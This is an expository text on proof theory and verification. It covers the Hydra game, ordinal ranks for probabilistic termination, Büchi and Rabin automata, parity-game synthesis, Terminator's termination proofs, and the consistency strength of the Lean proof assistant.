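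Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris published a game in 1982 that needs much larger ordinals. The Hydra is a finite tree, and its heads are its leaves. In each round Hercules cuts off a head. If the head was attached directly to the root, nothing grows back. Otherwise, the Hydra grows new copies of what remains of the part of the tree that starts at the head's parent. The copies grow from the parent's own parent, and their number increases by one each round. Hercules wins when only the root is left.

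We can prove that he always wins by assigning an ordinal to each node. A leaf gets 0, and any other node gets the sum of ω^α over its children, where α is the child's ordinal and the largest terms come first. The tree's ordinal is the one at its root, which is always below ε₀.

The table follows a chain of three edges in a version where each cut leaves four copies of the remaining part, counting the original.

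| After round | Tree | Heads | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A chain of three edges | 1 | ω^ω |
| 1 | The root has one child, with 4 heads | 4 | ω⁴ |
| 2 | The root has 4 children, with 3 heads each | 12 | ω³·4 |
| 3 | The root has 3 children with 3 heads each and 4 with 2 heads each | 17 | ω³·3 + ω²·4 |

The ordinal falls even though the number of heads grows. In general, a cut replaces a term ω^(α+1) with finitely many copies of ω^α, or makes a similar replacement inside an exponent. The result is smaller however many copies appear. A decreasing sequence of ordinals must end, so Hercules wins whichever heads he cuts.

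The argument above uses the principle that every descent through the ordinals below ε₀ ends, which PA cannot prove. Kirby and Paris also proved that PA cannot show by any other argument that every computable strategy for Hercules wins.

The limit applies only to the general claim. For one starting tree and one computable strategy, elementary arithmetic (EA) can prove, by recording the entire game, that Hercules wins, though the record may be extremely long. The limit also depends on the growth in the number of copies. If a cut never left more than b − 1 copies, one could replace ω with the number b throughout. The ordinals would then become whole numbers that still decrease in every round, and primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) would be enough for the proof.

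### A Hydra that tosses coins

In Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana's version of the game, the Hydra has a growth capacity g, which starts at 4. Hercules follows a fixed computable strategy, and a scheduler plays for the Hydra. A round goes as follows:

1. Hercules cuts off a head. If it was attached to the root, the round ends.
2. Otherwise the scheduler decides whether the Hydra should try to evolve. An attempt kills the Hydra with probability 1/2, which ends the game. If the Hydra survives, g becomes 4g, and the scheduler may try again.
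3. When the scheduler stops evolving, the Hydra grows g − 1 new copies of the remaining part, by the same rule as before.

If the scheduler never evolves, the chain of three edges lasts 342 rounds. An evolution in the first round succeeds with probability 1/2, and the game then lasts about 2 × 10¹⁹ rounds if the scheduler doesn't evolve again.

The expected length is nevertheless finite under every scheduler. Once the scheduler's choices are fixed, the Hydra can survive in only one way. In the game where it survives, the ordinal falls every round, so either the game ends after finitely many rounds or the scheduler keeps evolving forever in one round. Endless evolution adds only a finite amount to the expected length, because each attempt halves the chance of survival.

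No ranking supermartingale can prove this. Start with a chain of two edges, whose ordinal is ω, and suppose a real-valued function assigns it the value m and falls by at least 1 on average in each round. After n successful evolutions, which have probability 2⁻ⁿ, the first cut leaves 4ⁿ⁺¹ heads attached to the root. Hercules has to remove them one at a time, so the function must be at least 4ⁿ⁺¹ there. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana use the more cautious figures 4ⁿ and 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which give

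m ≥ 4ⁿ/2ⁿ⁺¹ = 2ⁿ⁻¹ for every n.

No real number m satisfies this, because the scheduler can make n as large as it likes. The ordinal ω works as a rank because it is larger than every finite number of heads. For larger trees, Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana show that the smallest suitable rank is the tree's Kirby–Paris ordinal whenever that ordinal is infinite, so ranking the game requires ordinals up to ε₀.

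The Kirby–Paris theorem also limits what can be proved about this game. Suppose the scheduler evolves just often enough that, after t rounds, the Hydra has survived with probability at least 1/t and has a growth capacity of at least t. If the surviving game never ended, its expected length would be at least 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. A proof that the expected length is always finite would therefore prove that Hercules wins against a Hydra that grows at least as fast as the original. Like PA, ACA₀ cannot prove this for all trees and strategies. ATR₀ can, because it proves that ε₀ is well-ordered. ACA₀ is enough for any one starting tree.

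Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana turn the argument into a general proof rule. Each state gets an ordinal rank, and the expected time to reach a lower rank from that state must have a bound that does not depend on the scheduler. The rule applies only to programs in which every coin toss either ends the run or lets it continue, as in the Hydra game.

Without that restriction the rule would be unsound. For example, a program might toss a coin until it lands heads, multiplying z by 4 at each toss, and then count down from z. A rank of ω during the tosses and z during the countdown satisfies the other conditions, but the expected running time is infinite, because stopping after k tosses contributes about 2⁻ᵏ · 4ᵏ = 2ᵏ steps to it. A computer can translate any program into the restricted form without changing whether its expected running time is finite.

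### Why ε₀ is not the end

An ordinal is computable if it is the length of a well-ordering of whole numbers that a computer can decide. The computable ordinals extend far beyond ε₀ and Γ₀. The smallest ordinal that is not computable is called ω₁^CK, after Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene.

To show that finite expected running time requires all the computable ordinals, Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana start from a computable tree whose nodes may have infinitely many children. They build a program in which the scheduler walks down the tree:

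1. The scheduler picks the next child by staying in a loop for as many passes as the child's number requires. Each further pass ends the program with probability 1/2.
2. If the program has survived with probability p, it waits for 1/p steps. This adds p · 1/p = 1 to the expected running time.
3. The program checks whether the chosen child is in the tree. If it is, the scheduler picks again from there, and otherwise the program soon stops.

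If the tree has an infinite path, the scheduler can follow it, and the expected running time is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. If every path is finite, the scheduler eventually must leave the tree or stay in the picking loop forever, and the expected running time is finite either way.

Every tree without infinite paths has an ordinal. Leaves get 0, every other node gets the smallest ordinal greater than those of all its children, and the tree's ordinal is that of its root. Every computable ordinal is the ordinal of some computable tree. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana slightly modify the program and show that any rank satisfying their rule must then be at least as large as the tree's ordinal.

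Therefore, no single theory can prove every true claim that a program has finite expected running time. If a theory includes ACA₀ and proves only true claims of this kind, its proof-theoretic ordinal is computable. A tree with a larger ordinal gives a program that has finite expected running time, but the theory cannot prove this. Moving from ATR₀ to ZFC, or from ZFC to ZFC∞, makes more of these claims provable, but some true ones always remain unprovable.

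Every theory T also leaves some true cases of termination with probability one unproved, as the coin-tossing search for a contradiction in T shows. Adding every true statement about whole numbers as an axiom, if that were possible, would settle every case of termination with probability one, but not every case of finite expected running time.

### What deadlines and numbers change

Engineers are unlikely to run into this difficulty, because it requires both infinitely many states and a scheduler whose choices can delay termination without limit. Without a scheduler, finite and bounded expected running time are equivalent. All three kinds of termination are equivalent when a program has finitely many states. If such a program terminates in even the weakest sense, then from every state it has at least a fixed chance of stopping within a fixed number of steps, whatever the scheduler does, and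 this bounds its expected running time.

A bound of this kind can still be too large to be useful. If the second example program keeps z in a 64-bit variable and halts before an overflow, k can be at most 31, and the countdown can add as many as 2³¹ (about 2.1 billion) steps to the average. Limiting the scheduler to 10 passes reduces this maximum to 1,024 steps. This limit is a better remedy than a stronger theory, which could prove that the expected time is finite but could not shorten it.

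As with convergence rates, including a numerical bound in the claim simplifies its logical form. "The expected running time is at most 50 steps under every scheduler" is a Π₁ statement, because for each m a computer can calculate the largest expected running time under any scheduler, counting only the first m steps. For any given input, a finite computation can check the claim "The program stops within 1,000 steps with probability at least 0.999".

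The same is true of the most direct probabilistic safety claim, that the chance of ever leaving a safe region is at most 1%. One certificate for this claim is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 0.01 or less and is at least 1 everywhere outside the region. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana use regions that have such a limit on the chance of leaving to prove lower bounds on the probability of termination. They also found a counterexample to an earlier rule of this type and corrected the rule.

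Finding a certificate is still difficult. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2023) knew of few algorithms that search for ordinal ranks, even for programs without coin flips. They suggested starting with lists of numbers (a₀, …, aₙ), which correspond to ordinals below ω^ω. Complete algorithms exist for narrow classes of programs. In *Deciding Termination of Simple Randomized Loops*, Meyer and Giesl (2025) proved that an algorithm can decide whether certain loops have finite expected running time on all inputs. These are single loops with a linear condition that randomly choose between two linear updates, where the updates are diagonalizable and give the same result in either order.

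### Continuous distributions and recent tools

The programs so far toss coins, but models of physical systems and networks often draw a real number, such as a waiting time. The completeness proof for termination with probability one does not extend to programs that draw real numbers, because it assigns a natural number to each state and these programs have uncountably many states. In 2024 Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana left open whether programs with continuous distributions have a sound and relatively complete proof rule in a suitable formal language.

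*Formal Reasoning about Performance Models* (Labbadi, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) solved part of this problem. Its rule for proving that a system reaches a goal with probability one again combines a supermartingale V with a distance U, both now real-valued. Earlier completeness results assumed that nearby states behave similarly, which fails for a program as simple as "draw y between 0 and 1, and succeed if y is at least 1/2". The new completeness proof does not need this assumption.

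"Complete" has a weaker meaning here than in the 2024 paper. Whenever a system reaches its goal with probability one, functions V and U that satisfy the rule exist, but Labbadi and colleagues do not show that arithmetic, or any other particular language, can define them. Their programming language also has no adversarial scheduler, since its event queue always runs the earliest event. Whether there is a relatively complete rule for programs with both continuous distributions and a scheduler therefore remains open.

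Labbadi and colleagues also report that an earlier rule for general state spaces is unsound. The new rule allows V to rise from states near the goal, so a run can jump from there to a state where V is large. The earlier rule let the guaranteed progress in U depend on V, so the guarantee could become arbitrarily weak after such a jump. A run could then come near the goal repeatedly without a fixed chance of reaching it. In the new rule, the guarantee depends on U, which is bounded near the goal and falls with each successful step.

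Two papers from 2025 appear to rely on the faulty rule. *On Certificates for Almost Sure Reachability in Stochastic Systems* determines when linear systems with random disturbances reach a target with probability one, and *Sum-of-Squares Certificates for Almost-Sure Reachability of Stochastic Polynomial Systems* uses optimization to compute certificates for polynomial systems. Their certificates may well be valid, but someone should check them against the corrected conditions.

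To reduce the risk of such errors, Labbadi and colleagues built Leonides, a tool inside the proof assistant Lean that formalizes their language and the soundness of their rules. The user supplies V and U, and the tool helps prove the conditions. One application is a server that receives requests at random at rate λ and completes them at rate μ. Its queue empties with probability one exactly when λ ≤ μ. The expected time to empty is finite if λ < μ but infinite if λ = μ, because the length of the queue then behaves like the symmetric random walk.

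Queueing theory had already settled that example, but the tool also handles servers with timeouts and retries, for which there may be no exact formula. In a larger case study, Labbadi and colleagues proved that the nodes of a routing protocol almost surely end up sending their messages at the same time, even though the protocol's designers had added random delays to prevent this.

Other work extends certificates to properties beyond reaching a goal once. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) gives a complete rule for reactivity properties, such as "if requests keep arriving, answers keep coming", in systems with countably many states. *Complete Certificates for Temporal Specifications on Stochastic Differential Equations* (2026) does similar work for systems that change continuously under random noise, and proves that such a system reaches its target with probability one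 from a given state exactly when a certificate covers that state. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) bounds the probability that a system with a general state space satisfies its specification.

Engineers can also train a neural network to serve as the certificate and have a separate program check that it meets the conditions. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) surveys this approach. As with the certificates for ACAS Xu, nobody needs to trust the training. But the network can represent only some functions, and these may not include a suitable certificate even if the rule has been proved complete.

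## The theorems behind automatic verification tools

A pedestrian crossing needs a controller that runs forever and responds to every press of the button. Automatic tools can check that a controller does this, and some can build the controller from its specification. These tools rely on general theorems about infinite runs, and proving one of those theorems requires axioms far beyond Peano arithmetic (PA). However, checking a single finite controller requires only elementary arithmetic (EA).

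### A crossing and a Büchi automaton

Suppose that every second, the crossing records whether someone presses the button and whether the walk signal is on. A run is an infinite sequence of these records, and the specification requires that a walk signal eventually follows every press.

A Büchi automaton is a finite machine that reads an infinite sequence. It may have several possible next states at each step, and it accepts the sequence if some series of choices visits an accepting state infinitely often. This one accepts exactly the runs that violate the specification:

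- It starts in the state *watching* and can stay there whatever it reads. When it reads a press without a walk signal, it can also move to *unanswered*.
- *Unanswered* is the accepting state. The automaton stays there while the walk signal is off. If the signal comes on, it has no next state, and that series of choices fails.

To check a controller, a tool combines its states with those of the automaton into one finite graph and searches for a reachable cycle through an accepting state. If the controller gives a walk signal only when no car is coming, the tool finds a cycle in which cars keep coming and the automaton stays in *unanswered*. No such cycle exists if the controller also gives a walk signal whenever someone has waited a minute.

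The specification covers every infinite sequence of inputs, as a Π¹₁ statement does, but this finite search can decide whether it holds. If the graph has N states, any run that visits accepting states infinitely often visits one of them twice within its first N + 1 accepting visits, and the path between those two visits is a cycle. If the search finds no such cycle, every press is answered within N seconds, because a press that stayed unanswered for longer would also produce one.

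### Büchi's theorem

Tools usually have to construct the automaton from a formula. J. Richard Büchi proved in 1962 that an algorithm can decide every statement about the order of the whole numbers, even if the statement quantifies over sets of numbers. Addition and multiplication are not allowed. If B is the set of seconds with a press and W the set with a walk signal, the crossing's specification is

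∀x (x ∈ B → ∃y (y ≥ x and y ∈ W)).

The algorithm builds an automaton for a formula from automata for its parts. The hard step is "not", which requires an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences another one rejects. Swapping the accepting and non-accepting states does not work, because an automaton rejects a sequence only if every series of choices fails.

*The logical strength of Büchi's decidability theorem* (Kołodziejczyk, Michalewski and colleagues, 2016) shows that, over the base theory RCA₀, the claim that every Büchi automaton has a complement is equivalent to induction for Σ₂ statements. The decidability of Büchi's theory for formulas up to any fixed quantifier depth of at least five is also equivalent to this induction. RCA₀ with this induction is stronger than primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), but any statement it proves about whole numbers can also be proved in PA.

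The extra induction is necessary because acceptance depends on which states recur forever. Frittaion, Steila and Yokoyama (2016) prove in *The strength of the SCT criterion* that Σ₂ induction is also equivalent to the principle that, for every k and every infinite sequence of k colours, the set of colours that occur infinitely often exists. For any particular k, RCA₀ alone is enough. With five colours, for example, there are only 32 possible sets, and one of them must be the right one. Σ₂ induction is needed only to prove the principle for every k in a single theorem.

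### Building a controller by winning a game

Now suppose the walk signal may come on only when the road is clear. No controller can guarantee a walk signal after every button press, since the traffic may never stop. A fairer specification is that nobody waits forever if the road clears again and again. A tool can find a controller that meets this specification by solving a parity game between the controller and its environment, here the cars and pedestrians.

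| Position | Who moves | Possible next positions | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle: nobody is waiting | Environment | Idle, Waiting | 2 |
| Waiting: someone has pressed the button | Environment | Busy, Clear | 0 |
| Busy: someone is waiting and cars are coming | Controller | Waiting | 0 |
| Clear: someone is waiting and the road is clear | Controller | Waiting, Idle | 1 |

The controller wins an infinite play if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. If the play returns to Idle infinitely often, that priority is 2. If someone waits forever, it is 1 if the road clears infinitely often and 0 otherwise.

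The winning strategy is to move from Clear to Idle, which turns on the walk signal. This strategy is positional, meaning that each move depends only on the current position. It wins because, without the move from Clear to Waiting, every remaining cycle has an even highest priority, which is 2 on cycles through Idle and 0 on the cycle between Waiting and Busy. If the controller moves from Clear to Waiting instead, the cycle between those two positions has highest priority 1, so the controller loses, although it could have won from either position. *Certification for mu-calculus with winning strategies* (Hofmann and Rueß, 2014) gives a similar example to show that a solver cannot pick just any move that stays among the winning positions.

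Hofmann and Rueß use such strategies as certificates. An untrusted solver produces the strategy, and a small checker, which they propose to verify in the proof assistant PVS, looks for a reachable cycle whose highest priority is odd. The check takes low polynomial time, but finding the strategy can take much longer. According to *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time*, Robert McNaughton's method takes roughly nᵐ steps for n positions and highest priority m, and later methods reduced the exponent to about m/3. The paper then gives a quasi-polynomial algorithm.

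If no controller can meet the specification, the environment has a positional winning strategy, which the same method can check. Both answers therefore have short certificates, so the problem is in both NP and coNP, as *Lasso Games* (2026) notes. By contrast, some safe ReLU networks probably have no short certificate.

A game is determined if one of the players has a winning strategy. Arnold Beckmann and Faron Moller used S²₂, a theory weaker than EA, to prove that finite parity games are positionally determined.

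### Rabin's theorem and infinite games

A controller's responses to all possible inputs form an infinite tree. If the controller receives one yes-or-no input per second, every node has two children, and each node's label gives the controller's output. Michael Rabin proved in 1969 that an algorithm can decide whether any statement about this tree is true, provided the statement quantifies only over nodes and sets of nodes. Such statements can compare possible futures, as in "whatever has happened so far, some sequence of inputs returns the system to its starting state".

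The usual proof again needs complements, here of automata that read trees. At each node the automaton chooses a state for each child, and it accepts the tree if some series of choices satisfies the parity condition on every branch. In the corresponding game, a player called Automaton chooses the states and another called Pathfinder chooses whether to go left or right. If Automaton has no winning strategy, the proof needs a positional winning strategy for Pathfinder, which a second automaton can guess node by node and check. The game has infinitely many positions, so the theorem about finite games does not apply.

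Determinacy becomes a strong assumption for infinite games because a single strategy can answer infinitely many questions. This game has only three moves:

1. The first player names a program.
2. The second player replies either "it never halts" or "it halts within s steps", for some number s.
3. If the reply was "it never halts", the first player names a number t and wins if the program halts within t steps. Otherwise the second player wins if the reply was true.

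The first player has no winning strategy, because every program has a correct reply. If the game is determined, the second player therefore has a winning strategy, and that strategy solves the halting problem. More complicated rules for winning make determinacy stronger:

| Games | What is needed to prove them determined |
|---|---|
| Each move is 0 or 1, and every play ends after finitely many moves | WKL₀ |
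| Three moves, each any whole number | ACA₀ |
| Each move is any whole number, and every play ends after finitely many moves | ATR₀ |
| All parity games, with any number of priorities | Π¹₃-comprehension is enough, Δ¹₃-comprehension is not |
| Winning depends on conditions such as "every number occurs only finitely often", in any finite combination | More than full second-order arithmetic |

The first three results appear in *Binary Choice Games and Arithmetical Comprehension* (2025). Much earlier, Harvey Friedman showed that second-order arithmetic cannot prove determinacy for a still larger class of games. *The Limits of Determinacy in Higher-Order Arithmetic* (2024) calls his result perhaps the earliest in reverse mathematics.

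The fourth row comes from a 2015 paper by Kołodziejczyk and Michalewski. *How unprovable is Rabin's decidability theorem?* proves that the same limits apply to complementation of tree automata and to Rabin's theorem. Π¹₃-comprehension provides the set of numbers satisfying any formula of the form "for every set X there is a set Y such that for every set Z …", followed by quantifiers over numbers only. Δ¹₃-comprehension does so only if the formula's negation is equivalent to another formula of this form. Both theories lie between Π¹₁-CA₀ and full second-order arithmetic. Second-order arithmetic cannot define truth for all of Rabin's formulas at once, so the theorem must be stated separately for each level of set quantifiers. The lower limit already holds at the third level.

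The difficulty is again in proving every case at once. For each particular n, the theory Π¹₂-CA₀ proves that parity games with priorities from 0 to n are positionally determined. It also proves that if this holds for one number of priorities, it holds for the next. But it lacks the induction axiom needed to conclude that it holds for every n.

Over Π¹₂-CA₀, the general theorem is equivalent to the reflection principle that every Π¹₃ sentence provable in Π¹₂-CA₀ is true. The principle implies the theorem because Π¹₂-CA₀ proves each case of the theorem. But Π¹₂-CA₀, like any consistent theory of this kind, cannot prove its own reflection principle. Adding Δ¹₃-comprehension does not help, because it proves no new statements of this complexity. Pacheco and Yokoyama (2022) later proved a closely related equivalence over ACA₀ in *Determinacy and reflection principles in second-order arithmetic*.

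Many synthesis tools do not need Rabin's theorem. If the specification is a condition on each run separately, as in the crossing example, a tool can turn it into a deterministic automaton and then into a finite parity game. Σ₂ induction is enough to prove that the conversion to a deterministic automaton always works, and S²₂ proves that the finite game is determined.

### Ramsey's theorem and Terminator

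Other tools prove that code stops. Microsoft Research built Terminator to check that Windows device drivers always return control to the operating system. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko (2006) report that it found 8 termination bugs in 23 drivers, with run times from 5 seconds to 44 hours.

Terminator looks for several quantities such that, between any two moments of a run, at least one has fallen. Steila and Yokoyama (2015), in *Reverse mathematical bounds for the Termination Theorem*, give this example:

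```
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    if x > y: (x, y) := (y, 2^(x+y))
    else:     y := y − 1
```

From x = 3 and y = 2, the program first moves to x = 2 and y = 32, and it stops after 41 steps. For any two moments in a run, if the first branch has run between them, x has fallen, because nothing raises x. Otherwise only the second branch has run, and y has fallen.

Comparing only successive steps would not be enough. A loop that alternately moves 1 from x to y and back lowers x or y at every step but can run forever.

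The method works because a run cannot be infinite. If one were, we could colour each pair of its moments red if x falls between them and blue otherwise. Ramsey's theorem for pairs gives an infinite set of moments in which every pair has the same colour. Along that set, either x or y would fall forever through the positive whole numbers, which is impossible.

Steila and Yokoyama noticed that the argument uses only pairs of successive moments in the chosen set, so the other pairs can have any colour. For each fixed number of quantities, they proved that the termination theorem is equivalent to this weaker form of Ramsey's theorem. They also proved that if each step of a program is primitive recursive, and each quantity has a primitive recursive bound on how long it can keep falling, then the program's running time also has a primitive recursive bound. PRA can therefore prove that such a program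 terminates if it can prove which quantities fall.

A related technique, the size-change method, can prove that the Ackermann function terminates. Each recursive call in A(x, y) either lowers x or keeps x the same and lowers y. The method records these changes for every call and uses a finite test to check whether every endless series of calls would make some argument fall infinitely often. RCA₀ proves that the Ackermann function allows no endless series of calls, but like PRA, it cannot prove that the function halts on every input.

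Here even a single output of the tool needs more than PRA, and the general theorem needs still more. *The strength of SCT soundness* (Frittaion, Pelupessy and colleagues, 2017) proves that "every program that passes the test terminates" is equivalent over RCA₀ to the claim that ω^(ω^ω) is well-ordered. PA can prove this, since the ordinal is below ε₀.

### Trusting the tool or checking its output

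A safety case for the crossing can include the winning strategy and a check of its cycles. The case then doesn't depend on whether the solver has bugs or which axioms the solver's theory requires. The game still has to describe the real crossing, where a broken sensor might report a clear road.

If a tool gives only a verdict, the safety case has to rely on the theorem that the method is correct and on the code that implements the method. Hurd's *Proof Pearl* formalizes Terminator's analysis in higher-order logic and proves that a program terminates whenever the analysis succeeds. That removes doubt about the method, but Terminator's code could still contain a mistake. For most users the code is the greater risk, since even Π¹₃-comprehension is far weaker than ZFC.

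A safety case also needs a general theorem if it covers outputs that do not exist yet. Suppose a traffic system generates a new controller whenever the road layout changes, and its operator wants to prove in advance that every controller it installs will meet its specification. The system can run a checker that rejects any controller without a valid strategy. The theorem then only needs to show that the checker is sound, much like the theorem about the Imandra checker for neural networks. The pigeonhole argument for cycles proves this for all finite games, using at most Σ₂ induction and no determinacy.

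The checker does not guarantee that the solver will find a strategy, but for finite parity games, a correct solver always finds one for the controller or its environment. Termination tools cannot offer the same guarantee, because the halting problem is undecidable. A system that depends on a termination tool needs a safe fallback, such as keeping its old controller.

Systems with infinitely many states also need a different kind of certificate, since a checker cannot examine every cycle. One option is a progress measure, which labels the positions so that conditions on each move ensure that every infinite path satisfies the parity condition. *Solving First-Order Fixed-Point Logics via a Least-to-Greatest Transformation Based on Game Semantics* (2026) restates Marcin Jurdziński's theorem that such labels are sufficient, even for infinite graphs. Someone still has to prove that the conditions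 hold for infinitely many moves, and the strength of the theory they need depends on the system.

Rabin's theorem matters most when a tool decides a complicated formula about the infinite tree and returns only "true" or "false". Even then, the automata for one formula have a fixed number of priorities, so Π¹₂-CA₀ can justify the answer. The automata's size is a more serious obstacle, because each "not" in the formula can make them exponentially larger.

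## What the Lean proof assistant can prove, and how far its verdicts can be trusted

A proof assistant accepts a theorem only if a small program inside it, the kernel, has checked every step. Its verdict can be wrong either because the axioms contradict each other or because the kernel has a bug. Lean's axioms are among the strongest in common use, far stronger than needed for any guarantee described so far, and nobody has found a contradiction in them. But in July 2026, a bug led Lean's kernel to accept a false "disproof" of a famous conjecture.

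### Where the proof assistants stand

| Assistant | Logic | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| ACL2 | Recursive functions on finite data, with induction up to ε₀ | Just above PA |
| HOL Light, Isabelle/HOL | Simple type theory: an infinite type, functions between types, choice | Between full second-order arithmetic and ZFC |
| Rocq | Calculus of inductive constructions, to which users can add axioms | ZFC∞, if users add excluded middle and choice |
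| Lean | A close relative of Rocq's calculus, with choice among its standard axioms | ZFC∞ |

ACL2's position follows from Gentzen's proof, which shows that adding induction up to ε₀ to PA is enough to prove PA consistent. In simple type theory, every type is built from an infinite type in finitely many steps, mostly by forming function types. All these types fit among the sets built from the whole numbers by taking power sets finitely many times. ZFC proves that this collection exists, and therefore that simple type theory is consistent.

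Rocq and Lean are stronger mainly because they have universes, which are types whose elements are types. The type of whole numbers is an element of the universe Type 0, which is an element of Type 1, and so on. Below these is Prop, the universe of propositions. A proposition is also a type, and its elements are its proofs, so proving a theorem means constructing an element of that type. The kernel checks that the element has the right type.

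Universes alone do not make a theory strong. Martin-Löf type theory also has them, but Jeremy Avigad points out in Hanson's online discussion *Consistency strength bounds from Lean proofs* (2025) that its basic form is only as strong as ATR₀. Lean's Prop is more permissive, because a proposition may quantify over any type, including Prop itself. Lean also has the axiom of choice.

### Sets as trees, types as sets

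Logicians measure Lean's strength by modeling set theory inside Lean and Lean inside set theory. Benjamin Werner gave both constructions in 1997 for a calculus like Rocq's, and Mario Carneiro adapted the second construction to Lean in 2019.

In Werner's model, a set is a tree made up of an index type A from Type 0 and, for each element of A, another tree, called a branch. The empty set has an empty index type, and {∅} has the empty set as its only branch. Two trees are equal if every branch of each equals some branch of the other, so order and repetition do not matter. A tree x is an element of y if x equals one of y's branches. The power set of a tree with index type A has a branch for every function from A to Prop, because each such function selects some of the tree's branches.

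Replacement is the hardest axiom of ZFC to verify. If each element of a set is related to exactly one other set, Replacement collects those other sets into a new set. Building the tree that represents this new set requires a function that produces a branch for each index, but the hypothesis only provides a proof that a suitable branch exists. Lean normally does not let a construction extract an object from such a proof. The axiom of choice removes this restriction, and Kirst and Smolka (2018) use a similar assumption to build larger models in Rocq.

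With Type 0 and Type 1, the trees form a model of ZFC. Adding Type 2 gives larger trees, including one that has all the smaller trees as its branches. This tree represents a set that is closed under every operation of ZFC, so the set's size is a strongly inaccessible cardinal. In general, n + 2 universes give ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals.

Carneiro's model goes in the other direction, interpreting each Lean type as a set. A false proposition becomes the empty set, and a true one becomes a set with one element. Each universe above Prop becomes the collection of all sets below some inaccessible cardinal, so types built inside the universe stay inside it. Carneiro proves that whenever Lean's rules give an expression a type, the expression's interpretation is an element of the set for that type. A proof of False would be an element of the empty set, so no such proof exists. A single Lean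 proof uses only finitely many universes, so finitely many inaccessible cardinals are enough to interpret it.

### The same theorems about numbers

Together the two models show that Lean and ZFC∞ are equiconsistent. Bresolin and Mamino proved the more useful result that a sentence of second-order arithmetic is provable in Lean exactly when it is provable in ZFC∞. The sentence has its usual interpretation in each system, with the numbers being the elements of the type Nat in Lean and the finite ordinals in ZFC∞.

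**From ZFC∞ to Lean.** A proof of a sentence in ZFC∞ uses finitely many axioms, so it needs only finitely many inaccessible cardinals. Werner's model of ZFC with that many inaccessibles then gives a Lean proof that the sentence holds for the model's numbers. Those numbers are trees, but the sentence has to be proved for Nat, Lean's type of natural numbers. Bresolin and Mamino therefore match each element of Nat with a tree, prove that the matching respects addition and multiplication, and extend it to sets of numbers. They checked this step in Lean.

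**From Lean to ZFC∞.** In Carneiro's model, a Lean proof of the sentence becomes an element of a set, so ZFC∞ proves that this set is not empty. Bresolin and Mamino calculate that Nat becomes a copy of the finite ordinals in the model. The set is therefore nonempty only if the sentence is true of the ordinary whole numbers. ZFC∞ can prove this too, so it proves the sentence.

Equiconsistency would not have been enough, because ZFC is equiconsistent with ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", and the two theories differ on the Π₁ statement that ZFC is consistent. The same problem arises inside Lean, which proves that ZFC is consistent but can also construct a model of ZFC in which "ZFC is inconsistent" holds. That model's numbers include extra elements not found in Nat, one of which encodes the supposed contradiction. A theorem about that model's numbers may be false of Nat, so the proof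 has to use a model whose numbers match Nat.

Bresolin and Mamino describe ZFC∞ as ZFC with "infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals", but their proof works for the theory with a separate axiom for each n, stating that at least n of them exist. A single axiom asserting that infinitely many exist would be stronger, because it would prove the theory with separate axioms consistent, and therefore Lean too, whereas Lean cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's theorem.

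The equivalence covers every kind of guarantee described so far, from Π₁ claims about a controller to Π¹₁ claims about schedulers. It does not cover claims about all functions on the real numbers, such as the existence of an EMX learner. James Hanson expects the equivalence to extend to many such claims, and suggests in Rute's online discussion *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?* (2025) that it holds for statements about any structure that ZFC can define uniquely.

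According to Bresolin and Mamino, their proof also implies that a program could translate Lean proofs about numbers into Isabelle/ZF, a version of Isabelle based on set theory, where a different kernel could check them. Someone would first have to formalize Carneiro's model in Isabelle/ZF.

### How little of Lean already reaches ZF

Lean does not need the axiom of choice to prove the consistency of ZF (ZFC without that axiom), even though the tree model needs choice for Replacement. Carneiro (2026) proved in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* that Type 0, Type 1 and the law of excluded middle (every proposition is true or false) are enough.

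The proof relies on an exception to the rule that constructions cannot use proofs. Lean allows recursion along any relation on elements that are "accessible", which roughly means that no infinite descent starts from them. The recursion follows the structure of the proof of accessibility. Carneiro uses this to turn an ordinal described only by a proposition into a tree.

For a positive whole number n, the recursion calls itself on n − 1 and returns the successor of the result. It can't decide whether n is positive, so it takes the union of the results over all proofs that n is positive. For 0 there are no such proofs, so the union is empty, which is the right answer. Larger ordinals require many calls at once, and the recursion uses the result of an early call to determine how many more to make.

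This method either reaches every ordinal, in which case Replacement holds for the trees, or stops at some level of the set-theoretic hierarchy, in which case that level is a model of ZF. Either way, ZF is consistent. The Lean proof has about 2,000 lines. Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of them and also proposed the recursion. Carneiro expects the argument to carry over to Rocq. Whether Lean can prove ZF consistent without even excluded middle remains open.

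Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on. The list for this theorem is empty because the theorem's statement includes excluded middle as a hypothesis. An empty list therefore does not show that a proof could be carried out in a weak theory. The list also leaves out Lean's rules for types, which give Lean much of its logical strength.

### Counting universes

Counting universes gives a better measure. In Rute's online discussion *Theory of Lean with n universes* (2024), Carneiro suggests imagining a kernel that reports an error on any universe above the 18th. Any theorem this kernel accepts is provable in ZFC with about 18 inaccessible cardinals. The count must include universes that appear only while the kernel is checking the proof. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, seems to need only four or five universes.

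This means that someone relying on a Π₁ safety theorem needs only ZFC with a few inaccessible cardinals to be consistent, rather than ZFC∞. But the bound is crude, and Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, recalls that an earlier count assigned several universes to a trivial fact about finite sets. Even the definition of a group involves a function into a universe, though ordinary mathematics needs no inaccessible cardinals to define a group.

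Fermat's Last Theorem may need far weaker axioms than Lean uses to prove it. Buzzard says that Andrew Wiles's proof never uses inaccessible cardinals, and many logicians suspect that PA can prove the theorem. Any proof in Lean nevertheless uses universes, including the one that Anthropic's AI wrote in 11 days. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) gives the length of that proof as 13 million lines.

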